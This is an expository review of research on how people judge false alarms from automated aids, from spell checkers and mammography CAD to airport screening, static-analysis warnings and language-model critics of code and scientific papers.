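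The thesis also casts doubt on the difference in speed. The 2023 paper states that participants were assigned at random, but Roden reports accidentally putting all 20 students from one class session in the group with fewer false alarms. Most of the people who volunteered outside class were in the group with more false alarms, and the volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for all participants. If all 11 volunteers were in that group, excluding them would reduce the difference between the groups from 5.3 minutes to about 2. False alarms may still have slowed people down, but probably by less than 40%.

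Other research suggests that the share of alarms that are real can affect how well people tell real alarms from false ones. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on a set of alarms that was either 52% or 12% real, then judged a set that was 32% real. Those trained on the 52% set caught more of the real alarms and accepted fewer false ones. People who rarely see a real alarm may not learn what one looks like. In a study by Sawyer and Hancock, people were worse at detecting malicious emails when only 1% of messages were malicious, a much lower share than in Layman and Roden's experiment.

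### Noticing that more flags are false

When real problems are rare, a small change in how often a detector flags problem-free cases can greatly change the share of its flags that are false. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* gives a hospital example in which 2% of patients are deteriorating. If a warning score flags 4% of the other patients instead of 1%, the share of its flags that are false rises from about one-third to two-thirds.

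Users who notice such a change can demand more evidence before they accept a flag. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an aid has to become before people notice. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 screens, the aid's accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

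By the end, a typical participant was 50% likely to report a problem when accuracy fell by an estimated 2.5 points from 75%, compared with 4.6 points from 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start leads people to dismiss early errors as chance.

However, users of the less reliable aid were also more likely to report a decline in its accuracy that had not happened. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would do this 31% of the time with the 75% aid and 9% of the time with the 90% aid. When accuracy really fell by 10 points, they would report a decline 91% of the time with the 75% aid and 94% with the 90% aid. People were therefore better at telling a real decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90%, even though they were less likely to report small declines. The analysis combined the aid's false alarms with its misses, so it does not show how quickly people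 notice an increase in false alarms alone.

### Why skilled users see more false flags

Users can also lower a detector's precision by doing their own work well. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, argue that the value of a warning often depends on the operator as well as the system. Good operators prevent many of the problems that should trigger a warning, but the system still gives false alarms during normal operation, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false.

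Editing a text works the same way. Suppose Dora and Emil each get a 2,000-word report with 60 misspellings and read it through before running a spell checker. Dora corrects 50 of the errors and Emil corrects 20. The checker then flags 80% of the remaining errors and 1% of the correct words. Both editors correct 75% of the flagged errors and misspell 10% of the falsely flagged words.

| | Emil | Dora |
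|---|---|---|
| Errors left before the checker runs | 40 | 10 |
| True flags | 32 | 8 |
| False flags | 20 | 20 |
| Precision of the flags | 62% | 29% |
| Errors repaired because of flags | 24 | 6 |
| Words spoiled because of flags | 2 | 2 |
| Total errors at the end | 18 | 6 |

Dora still produces the better text, but the checker helps her much less. It removes a net 22 errors from Emil's text and only 4 from hers. Although the two editors respond to true and false flags in exactly the same way, a quarter of the flags Dora accepts are false, compared with about 8% of Emil's. This makes her seem to be a worse judge of flags than Emil.

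Emil and Dora should respond differently. If both kinds of error are equally bad, then by the rule for β* in the first section, Emil should accept a flag when the evidence for an error is at least 0.6 times as strong as the evidence against it. Dora's threshold is 2.5, so she should require about four times as much evidence as Emil. A skilled user who overrules the detector more often than a beginner may be responding sensibly to less precise flags.

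Dora's position may be worse than the table shows. The errors she overlooked are probably the least obvious ones, so the checker may miss some of them too. If it flagged only half, she would see 5 true flags and 20 false ones, a precision of 20%. The true flags would also be hard to tell from the false ones, because the errors look much like correct words.

Meyer and Bitan showed in a process-control experiment that warnings can lose value. The same reasoning implies that an alarm's precision can fall as its operators gain experience, even if nobody changes the alarm. An engineer who looks only at the rising share of false alarms might wrongly conclude that the detector has deteriorated.

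This could happen with hospital monitors. Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004), in *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, point out that nurses' routine care makes emergencies less likely. That care can also set off false alarms, for example when a nurse temporarily removes a sensor. Attentive nursing can therefore reduce the number of real alarms and add to the false ones. The researchers left out alarms that sounded while a nurse was treating the baby and did not compare nurses by skill, so the study does not test Meyer and Bitan's argument directly.

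Even without those alarms, each monitor sounded almost 17 times an hour. Nurses treated the baby within a minute of about 10% of alarms, no more often than in any other minute. But about half of the alarms stopped within five seconds, and nurses seemed to disregard these. When an alarm from the oxygen sensor lasted longer, nurses treated the baby within a minute 20% of the time. Nurses can quickly dismiss many alarms by their duration, but this won't help with a false alarm that persists, as might happen if a baby keeps moving the arm with the sensor on it.

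Most experiments on false flags exclude this effect by giving everyone the same items. In the spell-checker study by Gadala and colleagues, for example, good and weak spellers edited the same passages. Good spellers who check their own writing would probably see a lower share of true flags, because they make fewer errors. If they accepted false flags as readily as they did in the study, the checker would help them less than the results suggest.

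## Whether professional skill protects against false prompts

Radiologists have years of training in the very task that a detection aid supports, so they should be among the people best able to recognise its false flags, which they call false prompts. Recent studies suggest that experienced readers of medical images do reject false prompts more often than beginners. But in older research on mammography, the best readers seemed to overlook more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

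### Fifty readers and 180 mammograms

In breast screening, a reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial of a computer aid that places prompts on suspicious areas. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each examined the same 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with prompts and once without. On average, the aid did not significantly change how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they recalled by mistake.

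Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial to see whether this average hid opposite effects on different readers. They looked only at the 60 cancers, and took two measures from the readings without prompts:

difficulty of a cancer = share of readers who missed it

ability of a reader = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

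A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women has an ability of 0.6. One who recalls everybody scores 0, because she doesn't distinguish the cancers from the healthy women. The 50 readers' abilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Eighteen of the cancers had a difficulty of 0 because every reader found them unaided.

The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability recalls a cancer of a given difficulty. One used the readings with prompts and the other the readings without. Each regression began with a constant and gained or lost terms, such as difficulty multiplied by ability, for as long as the change improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. The effect of the aid is the difference between the two estimates:

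impact = chance of recall with prompts − chance of recall without prompts

For a reader of ability 0.51 and a fairly easy cancer (difficulty 0.28), the chance of recall rose from 66% to 75%. For the best reader and a cancer that half the readers missed, it fell from 74% to 51%.

To check these estimates against the raw data, Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With the aid, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), and the six strongest readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). This amounts to about 32 additional detections in nearly 2,000 readings of easy cancers by the weaker readers, and about 13 additional misses in 89 readings of difficult cancers by the strongest.

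The loss among the strongest readers is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing line of 0.65 after seeing where the estimated effects changed sign, and only six readers were above it. Without prompts, these six found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers found 29%. Any part of that difference due to luck would tend to disappear on a second reading, with or without an aid, so luck could account for up to 11 of the 14.5 points lost. Povyakalo and colleagues consider such an effect unlikely to matter much, because ability and the share of cancers found were not significantly correlated (p = .08), but with 50 readers that is weak evidence.

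If the loss is real, false prompts may not have caused it. The aid correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so the strongest readers got little help where they needed it. Like the skilled writers in Galletta's experiment, they may have relied too much on the absence of a flag.

### How the same readers responded to false prompts

The trial provides less evidence on whether stronger readers were better at rejecting false prompts. Most of the healthy women's images carried at least one false prompt, so readers who accepted them should have recalled more healthy women when using the aid. Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that the aid's effect on these recalls differed between more and less able readers. This is the only comparison by ability in this research that bears on false prompts, and it is indirect because a reader may recall a woman for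 something the aid did not mark.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn the areas that concerned them and rated each for suspicion. This allowed the researchers to compare what readers thought of the same spot with and without a prompt on it. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Effect of seeing the prompt | Reader marks the area at all | Reader rates the area as suspicious |
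|---|---|---|
| True prompt, on a cancer | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| False prompt, on something else | +12.3 | +4.9 |

Gadala's thesis describes the 12.3-point increase as a rise in areas judged malignant, but the figure covers areas marked at any level of suspicion. The increase in areas judged suspicious was 4.9 points, still more than the effect of a true prompt. By these figures, readers dismissed more than half of the extra areas that false prompts led them to mark.

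The extra suspicion also had little effect on the final decisions. Readers recalled a woman with cancer because of the wrong area 196 times with the aid and 196 times without it. However, this analysis used only forms from women with cancer, so it does not show how false prompts affected readers' ratings of areas in healthy breasts.

Alberdi and colleagues analysed the effect of prompts by reader ability, but only for correct prompts. These helped the less able readers most, mainly on cancers of moderate difficulty. Among the best 10–20% of readers, a correct prompt on such a cancer seemed to make a miss more likely. The researchers suggest that these readers had seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a doubtful area made them less suspicious of it. They measured ability over both sets of readings, which reduces the problem of lucky first readings, but the data still come from the same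 50 people.

An earlier experiment gave readers an aid that failed much more often. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues showed 60 cases to 20 readers with prompts, and later to 19 other readers without them. Half of the cases were cancers, and the aid had missed 20 of these 30. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

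| Type of case | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no prompts (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the aid recalled slightly fewer of the healthy women who had false prompts than readers without it, though the difference was not significant. They still made more errors in total, about 16 per reader compared with 13, because they missed more cancers. They did worst on the cancers without any prompts.

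Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the difference remained when they were left out. The unaided group was also no better qualified, with 6 radiologists to the aided group's 12. However, the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. The aided readers had also learned in the earlier trial that the aid caught most cancers, and they had no warning that it would now miss two-thirds of them.

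False prompts did more visible harm in ordinary practice. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of more than 200,000 women at 43 screening centres. Radiologists who used an aid recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies, but did not find correspondingly more cancers. Nearly all the prompts in a screening clinic are false, because cancer is far rarer there than in these test sets.

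### Missing something elsewhere in the image

A reader who rejects a false prompt can still miss a real problem if the prompt draws attention away from it. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no prompts. In each of the other four, an aid marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and produced either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

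The radiologists did better with the most accurate aid than with none, and their performance fell as the aid got worse. All seven showed this trend, including the increase in missed abnormalities away from the prompts, so skill does not seem to have protected any of them. False prompts had more effect on finding masses, while missing prompts had more effect on finding microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). The software and displays are now about 25 years old, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

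*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested professional airport security screeners with realistic X-ray images of cabin bags. The paper reports both 112 and 115 participants, and its analysis includes 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives with the help of a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious material. The detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, a precision of 60%.

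The three groups of screeners differed only in where the false alarms fell. In the first group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In the second, all 32 were on bags that contained a gun or a knife somewhere outside the frame. The third group had half of each. The two groups with misplaced alarms missed more knives than the first group, by about 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker and less consistent for guns, which are easier to see.

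The drop on the affected bags may have been larger than 8 points. In the group where every false alarm was misplaced, only half of the 32 knife images had a frame. If the whole drop came from those images, misplaced alarms lowered screeners' detection rate on them by about 16 points.

The screeners treated the detector with some skepticism. They accepted far fewer false alarms than true ones and rated their trust in the system at only about 3 out of 7. They had also practiced on 66 images with feedback, and the experimenters had told them before the test that an alarm could be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced alarm may lead screeners to end their search early. A screener who has worked out that the framed object is harmless may feel that she has dealt with the bag.

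The experiment shows that professionals who are good at rejecting a false alarm can still make an error because of it. It did not compare experienced screeners with new ones, and every group had the detector, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have done better without one.

### Experience and current AI systems

Since 2025, several studies have compared how readers with different levels of experience respond to false prompts. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Three had less than about a year of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers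 chose the scans so that the AI had marked something harmless in ten of them.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For some of the benign cases, the estimate was much too high. Ten of the trainees were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were further along and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

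The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also divided its 27 radiologists into three levels. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results for each level, but doesn't separate suggestions that were too high from those that were too low.

| Readers | Without the wrong advice | With the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues: harmless spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm** | | |
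| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |
| **Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: benign cases managed correctly** | | |
| Early trainees | 76% | 48% |
| Advanced trainees | 92% | 92% |
| **Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly** | | |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

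In all three studies, false prompts reduced accuracy least among the most experienced readers, and in two of them the prompts had no measurable effect on these readers. This contradicts the spell-checker experiments, where better writers seemed no better at resisting false flags. It does not overturn the older mammography result, which was about difficult cancers that the best readers overlooked, and none of the three studies was designed to test that.

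Training in the specific task may explain why these results differ from those for spelling. In the aneurysm study, the AI's false marks fell on normal structures that can look like aneurysms, such as a loop in a blood vessel or a slight widening where a small artery branches off. A neuroradiologist sees these structures every week and has a name for each. A good speller may have no such knowledge of a rare word that gets flagged.

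The samples behind the table are small. Each row for the aneurysm study comes from three people who judged the same ten spots, and each figure for benign cases in the trainee study comes from 25 answers. Kim and colleagues showed readers five correct examples to build their trust in the AI, then had them look at its marks first, which probably made the beginners more receptive. The trainees in the other study read descriptions instead of images, so they could not check whether the findings were there.

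An experienced radiologist who doubts an AI finding may still order more tests. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding even when they doubted it. In the experiment, however, the very experienced readers did not recommend more follow-up scans for false marks, while beginners recommended 21 instead of 9.

Other studies fit the same picture but provide weaker evidence. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, consultants were right in 45% of the readings where they and the AI disagreed, compared with 33% for junior residents. Consultants may have been better at judging when to disagree with the AI, or they may just have been better at reading mammograms. The study reports how many false positives each group rejected but not how many each accepted, so readers can't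 calculate a rejection rate.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* has a similar gap. It lists 24 cases in which at least five radiologists rightly rejected a fracture that the AI reported, but the list leaves out any false report that most of them believed.

### Whether total errors fall

The readers who accept the most false prompts can also be those whose total errors fall the most. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant. With the AI, they missed 11 fewer aneurysms and wrongly reported an aneurysm in about four or five more patients. The very experienced readers' detection rate and specificity changed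 little.

That balance depends on how many healthy patients receive a false mark. In the study, every patient without an aneurysm had a false mark. According to Kim and colleagues, about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so a group of 1,000 patients would include 20. At the rates above, the AI would help inexperienced readers find about 6 more of the 20. Each healthy patient with a false mark would have an additional 15% chance of a wrong diagnosis. If the two errors are equally bad, false marks in 41 healthy patients, or about 4% of the healthy group, would be enough to cancel the gain. Most doctors would accept more false findings than this to avoid missing an aneurysm, but the benefit for beginners can still disappear quickly in screening.

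When the detector is much better than its users, they can accept most of its false alarms and still become more accurate overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed 70% to 76% of the AI's false positives, but their area under the curve still rose from 69% to 90%. The area under the curve measures how reliably readers rate abnormal cases above normal ones, and 50% is chance. The AI disagreed with the reference diagnosis in only 12% of cases, so readers had little wrong advice to follow.

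Professionals can be good at rejecting false alarms and still make more errors overall if they face too many of them. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system replaced the first reader. The human second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong first reading by the AI as after one by a person. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it wrongly flagged more healthy women than human first readers did. Second readers also dismissed a few of the cancers the AI had found.

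False alarms often add some errors to professionals' results. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of research on lung nodules, lists five studies that counted readers' false positives per scan. The number rose with AI in four of them, in one case from 1.11 to 2.97, and fell slightly in the fifth.

Junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and can also be harmed most by incorrect ones, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on AI that looks for collapsed lungs. But the paper also found that specialists in emergency medicine improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors may still gain a lot from true alerts.

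### Developers and static-analysis warnings

Software developers face a similar task when they use static analysis, which examines code without running it and warns of possible bugs or security holes. Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities* that companies giving these warnings to developers assume any developer can tell which ones describe a real threat.

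*Improving software security with static automated code analysis in an industry setting* (Baca, Carlsson and colleagues, 2012), a later study of a commercial tool, gives reason to doubt this. Developers had difficulty classifying the tool's warnings, and some "corrected" safe code and created new vulnerabilities by doing so. These are spoiled items in the strict sense, and they are worse than a misspelled word because an attacker may be able to exploit them.

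General experience may not be enough to prevent this. In a test where people reviewed code for security flaws, the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this pattern if reviewers differed mainly in how readily they called something a flaw. The reviewers looked for flaws themselves, so the test is only indirect evidence of how they would treat a tool's warnings.

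Developers also see many false warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) collected 433 warnings from a tool that Tencent uses on its own code. Developers and professional reviewers judged 328 of them to be false, which gives a precision of 24%. The study uses these judgements as its ground truth, so it can't measure how often professionals misjudge a warning, though it describes the reviewers as highly unlikely to have dismissed a real bug.

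An experiment on this question needs warnings independently known to be true or false, and enough participants who handle such warnings for a living. Those participants are hard to recruit. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) had 24 people judge security warnings. Fifteen had at least three years of professional development experience, but 14 had never used a security tool of this kind, and only one was a security engineer.

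## People checking errors reported by language models

A static-analysis warning usually gives a rule and a line number. A language model that reviews the same code can also explain in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm could follow. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a critic, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. A function was supposed to open only files in a folder called *safedir*, so it checked whether the file's path began with that name. The critic commented that this was insecure because someone could give another folder a similar name.

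A programmer can test this argument. The path to a folder called *safedir2* also begins with *safedir*, so the function would wrongly open files there. If the critic had only flagged the line, she would have had to work this out herself. But in the same review, the critic objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require anything else. The two comments sound equally confident, and a reader who can't check them may accept both.

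A written argument could therefore raise a user's d′ by supplying knowledge she lacks. It could also just make her more willing to accept flags, true or false.

### Reasons written by the model and by the user

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that model to justify every answer, right or wrong. It still sometimes wrote that a wrong answer was incorrect.

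The published averages make it possible to work out roughly how many right and wrong answers each group accepted:

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 85.7% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 80.8% |

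The explanations barely changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, but they made people much more willing to accept both. Because most of the answers were right, this did little harm to overall accuracy. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. If half of the answers had been wrong, and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers had stayed the same, the explanation group would have judged 69% of the answers correctly and the other two groups about 82%.

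People with explanations also took the least time, 25 seconds per correct judgement compared with 46 for those with the whole article. They were just as confident. They accepted more answers mainly when these were lists or summaries, which take more work to check than a place name.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's judgement together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on examples the model got wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, found that those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. So the people most inclined to believe a false alarm may be the least likely to check the source.

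In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant persuaded participants less often when its claims were false than when they were true. But without feedback, participants who had seen only false claims later trusted the assistant as much as those who had seen true ones.

Reasons seem to help more when the user has to write them. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed. One of these recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

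| Students had to | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each suggestion | 81% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Also write a reason for each decision | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |

Writing reasons helped students tell good suggestions from flawed ones, rather than making them more sceptical of everything, but many of the reasons were thin. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion often wrote something like "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Those who accepted a bad plan for restructuring the proposal tended to repeat the benefits claimed in the suggestion. The 129 participants were all on the same course, so the experiment can't show whether experts would accept fewer flawed suggestions.

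*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing and less than 20% of their instructors' comments, without knowing which were which. They may have rejected more of the AI comments because those comments were worse.

Asking a language model for reasons can also change how often it raises false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models judged whether programs were correct. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 5.4 percentage points more of the programs counted as correct, while the share of defective programs they accepted hardly changed. Some of the rejected programs turned out to be defective. Across 2,082 paired verdicts on correct programs, the rejection rate rose by less, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

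### OpenAI's critics

McAleese and colleagues built their critics to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

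The finished system, CriticGPT, generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score. Each critique's score was its reward plus a bonus for every passage it criticised. Raising the bonus worked much like lowering an alerting threshold, because it produced longer critiques that covered more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

Contractors rated whether each critique contained at least one invented bug (a "fake problem"), from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), without knowing where the critique came from. A critique with five invented bugs could therefore get the same rating as a critique with one. The raters also had to recognise the invented bugs themselves, so the ratings probably understate the false alarms that were convincing enough to fool them.

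To see how people worked with the critic, the researchers had contractors write critiques either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code. They reviewed code with bugs that other contractors had already found:

| Critique written by | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
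|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. But they let enough invented problems through that their critiques still contained more than those of people who worked unaided. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted comments were false, so we can't calculate the contractors' d′. Every program in the comparison contained a known bug, so the study does not show how often a critic leads people to reject correct code.

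Two smaller tests measured people's decisions. In one, a language model critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw the report agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. The critic clearly found some real errors, but persuasion could explain part of the difference, because nobody independently checked which reports were true.

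In the other test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the remaining bugs were too subtle for the critic to find.

OpenAI now uses a later system to review its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* as a response to the growing volume of AI-written code, which people can no longer review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the system reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. According to ZenML's summary of this work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over finding every bug, and developers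 changed their code after 52.7% of the system's comments.

These figures show what users did and felt, but not whether they were right. A developer can act on a false comment or ignore a true one, and a positive reaction may only mean the comment was convincing. Trębacz also names developers' over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk.

### Checkers of scientific papers

Studies of AI systems that look for mistakes in scientific papers have mostly measured how well the detector performs. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used one run of GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second run to remove false positives. The researchers examined 316 mistakes the system reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. An author correcting one of these papers would have faced, on average, about four true flags and one false one.

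The researchers chose these 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. Precision may be lower in papers with fewer real errors. The researchers also confirmed the mistakes themselves, after seeing the checker's argument for each one. If they wrongly accepted some of those arguments, the true precision is lower than 83.2%.

The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to measure how many the checker missed, and it found 60% of them. That figure and the checker's precision were measured on different papers with different kinds of error, so they can't be combined to estimate how well the checker would do on a single text.

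In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

Litvak did not measure false positives, but the number of comments gives an idea of how much a user would have to check:

| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
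|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The best system wrote about 51 comments per paper and found about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may describe real problems that were already in the papers. Even if only half of them were false, though, an author would have to reject 22 false alarms per paper. Pooling the comments from all 11 systems in Litvak's ranking makes this much worse, because they wrote 3,641 in all, or 364 per paper, though many overlap. Without a count of the false ones, we can't tell whether a typical author would pass the break-even point and end up with a better paper.

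GPT-5.5 wrote 27% fewer comments with high reasoning than without it, but found slightly more of the planted errors. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little in a test this small.

In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Language models also report that something is missing when it is there.

### When experts judge the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and from three AI systems. A criticism counted as correct if its main point was true and clearly stated. The scientists rejected roughly one AI criticism in six. They accepted between 81.9% and 86.2% of each AI system's criticisms, compared with 92.3% for the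 best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst.

This again measures the detector, because the experts' judgements were treated as the truth, so we can't use it to work out how many false criticisms the experts themselves believed. However, two experts independently judged 908 of the criticisms, so we can see how far they agreed about the false ones.

They gave the same verdict in 85.8% of cases, but because they accepted nearly everything, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.28. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer a different correction, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low when one answer is much more common than the other. AC1 was 0.82.

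The lower of the two numbers is more informative about false alarms. If both experts rejected about the same share of criticisms, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11%. They would have agreed in rejecting about 36 of the 908 criticisms and disagreed about another 129. So when one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other would have agreed only about a third of the time. Specialists can therefore find it hard to say which criticisms are false, even with time to read the paper and the evidence. A precision figure based on one expert's judgement could change noticeably with another expert.

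The scientists' comments show why some false criticisms are harder to reject than others. One AI system wrongly reported that an air-quality paper did not correct for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real and the system quoted the paper accurately, so a reader who checked only the quotation would have found nothing wrong with the criticism. An expert could refute it by pointing to lines 489 to 496, where the paper described a correction. The scientists described this kind of mistake in 37 of their 260 comments on the AI systems' weaknesses.

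A more common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI systems lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. One system flagged a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The flag was accurate, but an expert dismissed it because the CERN laboratory keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to share it. This policy was not in the paper, so a reader needed one piece of outside knowledge to reject the flag, as with the login alarms from mobile phones.

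*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which all 22,977 papers under full review at a major AI conference received an AI review alongside the human ones. In a voluntary survey, paper authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor issues. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

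That could mean reviewers rejected weak criticisms, ignored good ones or had already found the same problems themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a randomised study with a similar uncertainty, in which 27% of conference reviewers revised their reviews after receiving automated feedback. Blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative, but the 27% figure does not distinguish good advice from bad.

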